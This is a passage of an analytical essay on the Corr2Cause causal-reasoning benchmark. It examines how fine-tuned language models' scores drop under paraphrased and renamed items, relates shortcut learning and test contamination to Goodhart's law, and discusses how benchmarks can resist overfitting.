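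Sun and colleagues tried a simpler form of the idea in 2025. They had Qwen3-32B write the correlations and independences in the premise as a graph in a fixed format, then answer with the graph in view. On the original test, F1 rose from 32.71 to 48.26, but accuracy fell from 78.40% to 78.23%. The published scores imply that the model found 118 of the 180 valid items instead of 61, and that its false positives rose from 132 to 191. Sun and colleagues' claim that the method greatly reduces false positives is therefore incorrect.

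The format of the graph also mattered. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, F1 was 32.1 when an undirected link was written as "a - b" and 36.2 when written as two opposing arrows. That gap could be partly luck, but an intermediate step such as the graph has its own surface wording, which can also affect results.

### Reasoning models and the record to late 2026

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long line of thought before they answer. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, by Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, tests two of them, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on Corr2Cause without fine-tuning. One version of the test puts all the PC instructions in a single prompt. The other uses separate prompts for the links, the colliders, the remaining directions and the hypothesis. A small program extracts each answer and passes it on.

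| Model | F1, one prompt | F1, four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B (a smaller version) | 48.56 | 65.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.57 | 79.83 |
| o3-mini | 66.28 | 83.83 |

The published scores imply that o3-mini found 140 of the 180 valid items with the four-prompt version, instead of 113, while its false alarms fell from 48 to 14. Splitting the work probably helps because an early mistake is less likely to go unnoticed than in one long answer, though it also gives the model more text in which to reason.

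These results show that o3-mini can solve most items in the original Corr2Cause test set without having been fine-tuned on Corr2Cause, but they don't cover reworded or renamed items. Unless the public data was in its training text, o3-mini has not been trained on the templates that would tie it to particular letters, so a large drop would be surprising. Qwen3.5-27B scored similarly on all three tests, which supports that expectation for one model.

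The highest published score without fine-tuning is an F1 of 93.2, which Roy and Parbhoo report for the language model GLM-5.1. When they asked it for the answer directly, it scored only 34.2. The gain came from their method, which asks the model about interventions and has a separate program choose the graph. The same method raised the score of the much older LLaMA-7B from 26.8 to 72.6.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. First, the method checks the hypothesis against only the most probable graph, but the Corr2Cause labels depend on every graph that fits the premise. If a chain and a fork both fit and the method chooses the chain A → C → B, it will accept "A directly causes C", which is labelled invalid. The model's answers about interventions can't resolve this, because the premise doesn't determine what would happen to C if someone changed A. It is hard to see how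 the method could score 93.2 if it worked exactly as described. Second, the paper gives two accuracies for GLM-5.1 on this test, 97.1% and 94.1%.

Roy and Parbhoo argue that fine-tuning is bound to fail on this task, because a model's scores for two nearly identical inputs can't differ much unless its weights grow very large. Their example, a chain and a fork that produce the same premise but supposedly need opposite labels, doesn't apply to Corr2Cause, where the same premise and hypothesis always have the same label.

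The paper's extended test has 18,000 items with 7 to 24 variables each. RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned on 1.3 million items of this kind, got 52.2% right overall. Its accuracy fell from 69.7% on systems of 7 to 10 variables to 35.1% on those of 21 to 24. GLM-5.1 with the paper's method got between 83% and 86%, because the figure differs between the paper's tables.

But every item in the extended test is invalid, so a program that always answers "no" would get 100%. The test measures only how well a model avoids false alarms, and a high score could reflect a tendency to answer "no" instead of good reasoning. RoBERTa may also have been unable to process the whole premise, since premises with only six variables come close to its usual length limit. The test also makes the problems larger without changing the names or wording, so it doesn't measure robustness to renaming or rewording.

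The paraphrased and renamed Corr2Cause sets are public, but no one appears to have published results on them for the newest frontier models. *CausalDS* (2026) tests OpenAI's GPT-6 on tasks that require causal analysis of data. GPT-6 had pass rates of 96.1% and 90.4% in two comparisons, against 81.0% and 69.0% for the earlier GPT-5.5. These results are strong evidence of progress in causal analysis, but the tasks are too different from Corr2Cause to show whether GPT-6 would give the same answers if the letters or phrasing changed.

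## In what sense is a shortcut-driven score a case of Goodhart's law?

Fine-tuning on Corr2Cause raises a model's F1 on that test but makes the F1 weaker evidence that the model can infer causes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Donald Campbell with noticing the problem independently before Goodhart.

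Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimising a proxy breaks its statistical relationship with the goal. Here the goal is a classifier that works out causal relations from the premise, and the proxy is its F1 on Corr2Cause.

Renaming lowered the fine-tuned GPT-3 Babbage's score from 78.19 to 43.28, but lowered the score of Qwen3.5-27B, which had not trained on Corr2Cause, only from 73.01 to 72.33. The models were released years apart and differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that a score in the seventies is better evidence of causal inference when the model hasn't trained for the test.

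The original scores are accurate. RoBERTa-Large MNLI's F1 of 94.74 measures how well it handles new items with the same letters and templates. Goodhart's law applies to the further step of concluding from this score that the model can do causal inference.

### Which variant fits?

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, which often occur together. In the table below, the basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019) and the rat example from *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018).

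| Variant | What breaks the link | Example | Counterpart in model testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for luck and other noise | A team drafts basketball players on height alone | The best of seventeen models was probably a little lucky |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches cases where the usual relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit | Training finds rules that fit the labels without the intended reasoning |
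| Causal | An intervention changes the measure without changing the goal | A teacher raises students' marks, but they learn nothing more | Test answers get into the training data |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals responds to the measure | Rat catchers in colonial Hanoi, paid per tail, cut off the tails and let the rats breed | A company tunes its model to top a leaderboard |

The extremal variant of Goodhart's law best describes shortcut learning. A person who got 95% of Corr2Cause right would almost certainly understand causal inference, because nobody could absorb the label patterns in 200,000 examples. Fine-tuning can pick up those patterns because it searches a huge range of possible rules for ones that fit the labels, and some of those rules get high scores by means a human test-taker would never use.

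The regressional variant is also present but is less serious. In its simplest form, a score is the goal plus random noise. If both follow a normal distribution and the noise averages zero, then

expected goal − average = [σ²(goal) / (σ²(goal) + σ²(noise))] × (score − average),

where σ² is the variance. If the two variances are equal, a model that scores 10 points above average is probably only 5 points above average in what the test is meant to measure. A higher score still predicts a better model, so the solution is just to discount the lead. *Embedded Agency* considers this the easiest variant to deal with for that reason.

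The adversarial variant requires someone with different goals, so it doesn't apply to a training procedure, which has no goals of its own. It could still apply to the people who run the training.

The cues were in Corr2Cause from the start, so optimisation did not create the flaw in the test. Accepting every collider hypothesis gives an F1 of 33.8, so a score in the low thirties was never good evidence of reasoning. But no off-the-shelf model in the 2023 experiment scored higher than that, and fine-tuning raised models' scores above 90. *Embedded Agency* describes Goodhart's law as optimisation amplifying small differences between what people ask for and what they want, which seems to fit this case.

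Whether a surface cue caused the drop also matters little here. If a model reasons well about A, B and C but cannot process Z, its original score still overstates its general ability. Calling the result a Goodhart effect is therefore a weaker claim than saying the model used a shortcut.

### Three meanings of "gaming" a test

People use "gaming" for several things that need different evidence. In the most innocent case, a model learns during training to rely on cues without anyone intending it. A perturbed test can detect this if it changes the relevant cue.

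Developers can also choose models, settings or training data because they raise the test score, even without using any test answers. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) cites a study in which fine-tuning language models on the training sets of question-answering and comprehension datasets doubled their performance. A perturbed test can catch tuning to a particular wording, but broad training on similar questions would raise scores on both the original and perturbed tests, leaving only a small drop between them.

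The third meaning is leakage, where test items end up in the training data. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture that included three copies of six whole benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for a version trained only on clean data. A perturbed test can reveal leakage if the model remembers the exact text of the questions, but rewording may make little difference to the score if it remembers their content.

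A drop doesn't show which of these happened, so it isn't evidence of cheating. All three may have affected Corr2Cause in mild forms that don't require bad intent. The text contains cues, the authors chose some training settings using validation data with the same wording, and the old version of the dataset probably had copies of test items in its training data.

### The authors' advice and their own table

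Jin and colleagues mention Goodhart's law in their conclusion. To avoid it, they recommend using Corr2Cause to test models that have not seen the dataset. For fine-tuned models, they say it is very important to report results on altered items alongside the ordinary test score.

The second recommendation has held up better than the first. In 2023, it was reasonable to call the test safe for existing models because its text was unlike their training data. But the dataset has now been public for years, and outsiders usually can't check whether a new model has trained on it. It would now be sensible to report scores on altered test sets for off-the-shelf models too.

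Their results show what can happen when someone chooses models by the original score alone. These averages are calculated from the published F1 scores of the seventeen fine-tuned models:

| Models, ranked by original F1 | Original | Paraphrased | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best four | 94.4 | 57.3 | 51.7 |
| Middle nine | 89.1 | 61.9 | 46.4 |
| Worst four | 77.1 | 62.5 | 41.3 |

The four models that scored best on the original test averaged 5 points lower than the four worst when the hypotheses were reworded, but 10 points higher when the variables were renamed. The best four's scores on the renamed test varied widely around their average, with the two RoBERTa models scoring 63 and 68 and the two GPT-2 models scoring 32 and 44.

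Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Across all seventeen models, ρ is −0.49 between the original and paraphrased scores and 0.36 between the original and renamed scores.

Neither correlation is precise. If the rankings were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as the paraphrase result about 5% of the time, and at least as strong as the renaming result about 15% of the time. Kendall's τ for the paraphrase comparison is −0.22, and chance would produce a value at least that strong more than 20% of the time. The evidence that better original scores go with worse paraphrased scores is therefore fragile. The models also come from only a few families, so they provide less information than seventeen unrelated models would.

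Approximate 95% confidence intervals for ρ run from −0.8 to 0 for paraphrasing and from −0.2 to 0.7 for renaming. A strong positive relationship between original and paraphrased scores is therefore unlikely, at least for models like these, and someone choosing among them by original F1 would learn little about how they handle new wording.

Results on the two altered tests are also almost uncorrelated (ρ = −0.05). RoBERTa-Large MNLI ranks first on the renamed test and second to last on the paraphrased one. Combining the two results into a single "robustness" score would be misleading.

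Among the eleven models with an original F1 below 91, a higher original score tends to go with a higher paraphrased one (ρ = 0.62). But the six models above 91 average only 56.3 on the paraphrased test, compared with 63.5 for the other eleven. Extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy tracks the goal up to a point and then fails, would produce this pattern. Normally distributed noise alone would not, because it weakens the relationship without reversing it.

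In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur.

The Corr2Cause pattern would be an example of the strong form if extra optimisation caused the fall in paraphrase scores among the six models that scored above 91 on the original test. A simpler explanation is that the type of model may matter more than how far training pushed the score. Four of the six are LLaMA or GPT-2 models, and the remaining GPT-2 model also did badly on paraphrases despite its lower original score. The cutoff of 91 was also chosen after seeing the results, which makes the pattern seem stronger than it is.

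Jin and colleagues report scores only for the finished models. A better experiment would save one model at intervals during fine-tuning and run every saved version on all three tests. If the paraphrased score rose and then fell while the original score kept rising, that would be good evidence of the strong form of Goodhart's law.

### Paraphrasing as a check on general benchmarks

Researchers have also used paraphrases to look for overfitting in general-purpose language models, whose training data is mostly secret. *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called C-BOD, in which a language model rewords each question but leaves the answer options unchanged. If the model being evaluated does significantly worse on the new wording by McNemar's test, C-BOD flags it as overfitted.

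They applied it to MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Of 27 open models, 22 did significantly worse when Claude 3.5 Haiku did the rewording. The paper reports an average loss of 2.15% across all 27, or 2.75% (the figure in the abstract) when counting only the significant drops. These are percentages of the answers a model originally got right, so the drops in points are smaller. GPT-5-mini, for example, fell from 90.56% to 88.35%, a drop of 2.2 points, or 2.44%.

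These drops are real but small, and "overfitted" is a strong word for them. With 14,000 questions, even a difference of about one point can be statistically significant. Cohen-Inger and colleagues also tested GPQA, a set of 546 difficult questions that they regard as less exposed to training because it is newer. At the same rewording setting, five of six models lost between 4% and 15% of their correct answers on GPQA. The small sample and a different rewording model may explain some of this loss. But if rewording can lower scores more on a less exposed test, a drop on MMLU is weak evidence that exposure caused it.

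They also found that larger models tended to lose more. Their fitted curve goes from a loss of about 1.3% at 1 billion parameters to 3.3% at 27 billion. They suggest that larger models rely more on familiar phrasing, but some small models had little accuracy to lose. Llama-1B scored 28% on a test where guessing gives 25%. Among OpenAI's models, the newer GPT-5-mini lost less than GPT-4o-mini, which fell by 3.46%. (The table of open models also has some inconsistent entries. Gemma-12B's accuracy supposedly rose slightly, yet the same row lists a net loss of 320 correct answers.)

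In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test with 34 models, six benchmarks and five paraphrases of each question. On MMLU, 28 models did better on the original wording than on typical mixtures of original and reworded questions, five did about the same, and one did worse. On average, models gave the same answer to all six versions of about 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

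The ranking of models barely changed. Kendall's τ between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. One reason is that the 34 models' average accuracies range from 24% to 87%, so a drop of a few points rarely changes their order. The fine-tuned Corr2Cause models had closer original scores and much larger drops. Among them, 39% of pairs stayed in the same order under paraphrase and 65% under renaming.

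Two rankings can have a high τ and still differ in ways that matter to someone choosing between similar models. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found that minor changes to a benchmark, such as reordering the answer options or selecting the answer by a different method, moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard.

Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models have trained on the older benchmarks, because more models tended to do worse on paraphrases of those. The correlation is only −0.33 across six benchmarks and isn't statistically significant, so this remains a guess. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) looks for overfitting by comparing 16 models' average accuracy on each question with their consistency across contexts. Many problems in HumanEval, a coding test, had high accuracy but low consistency, which the paper interprets as a possible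 sign of overfitting. This is a useful way to choose items for closer inspection, though fragile reasoning could produce the same result.

The smallest study in this group found the largest drops. Navarro Carranza tested two 7-billion-parameter models on about 600 school science questions from the ARC benchmark. When the questions were paraphrased, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 6 points on the easy questions and 7 on the hard ones, and Mistral-7B's fell by 10 and 6. Memorisation is one possible cause, but the study didn't check the training data. Some of the paraphrases changed the meaning, so poor rewording may explain part of the drop.

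### What if the altered test becomes the target?

A model can also train on paraphrases. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 13B for 16 passes on a reworded copy of the MMLU test questions. Its accuracy on the original questions rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about the level of GPT-4. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, the same training raised accuracy from 28.7% to 95.3%. The usual filter for leaked questions looks for long stretches of matching text, and it missed the reworded copies.

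This is a serious problem for methods like C-BOD. The model applied what it learned from one wording to another, so it would probably do well on further paraphrases too. Its score could drop only slightly on them even though that score was almost worthless as a measure of general ability.

Yang and colleagues created an extreme case on purpose, but reworded test items also get into training data by accident. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training items that look different from a test item but teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming site CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than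 6.5% of the duplicates.

They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items are duplicates of this kind. When they fine-tuned models on data with that proportion of duplicates from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points even on MuSR questions with no duplicate in the data. In their main experiments, the gains mostly didn't extend to related tests. This is less certain for MuSR, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the comparison test and a modest improvement might not have shown up.

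A perturbed test set can also become a target once it is published. The Corr2Cause sets are public and use one fixed paraphrase for each relation and one reversed alphabet. A developer could add exactly those changes to the training data and do well on both tests, while the model still failed on "A has a direct effect on B" or on variables called P, Q and R. Training on paraphrases is legitimate and can help. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on generated paraphrases of factual questions made models more accurate on reworded questions. But after such training, a good score on a test that uses the same kind of paraphrase is weaker evidence that the model can handle other kinds.

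Yang and colleagues recommend fresh, one-time exams, like programming competitions. This would be easy for Corr2Cause because a program writes the items and computes the labels. However, new items from the same program would contain the same cues, such as the high share of valid collider hypotheses. The MuSR result suggests the same problem, since training on some of a benchmark's questions also helped with questions the model hadn't seen. A fresh test should therefore change the templates, names and balance of labels as well as the items.

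Keeping the test secret prevents direct training on it, but also prevents outsiders from checking the labels or the wording. The problems with Corr2Cause's paraphrases are visible only because the paraphrases are public. Developers who submit many versions and keep the best are still selecting on the hidden score, so some regressional Goodhart remains. Testing a commercial model through its developer's service also usually means sending the questions to that developer.

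Random renaming is the best defence where it applies, because the tester can draw new names for every item each time the test runs. A developer who trains for this test has to make the model work with arbitrary names, which is what the test is supposed to measure. Optimising the proxy then also serves that part of the goal.

This works so well only because consistent renaming provably preserves the label. There is no comparable way to generate unlimited rewordings of ordinary English and be sure each one keeps its meaning. Random names also don't remove other cues, so the test would still need pairs of items with the same hypothesis but opposite answers.
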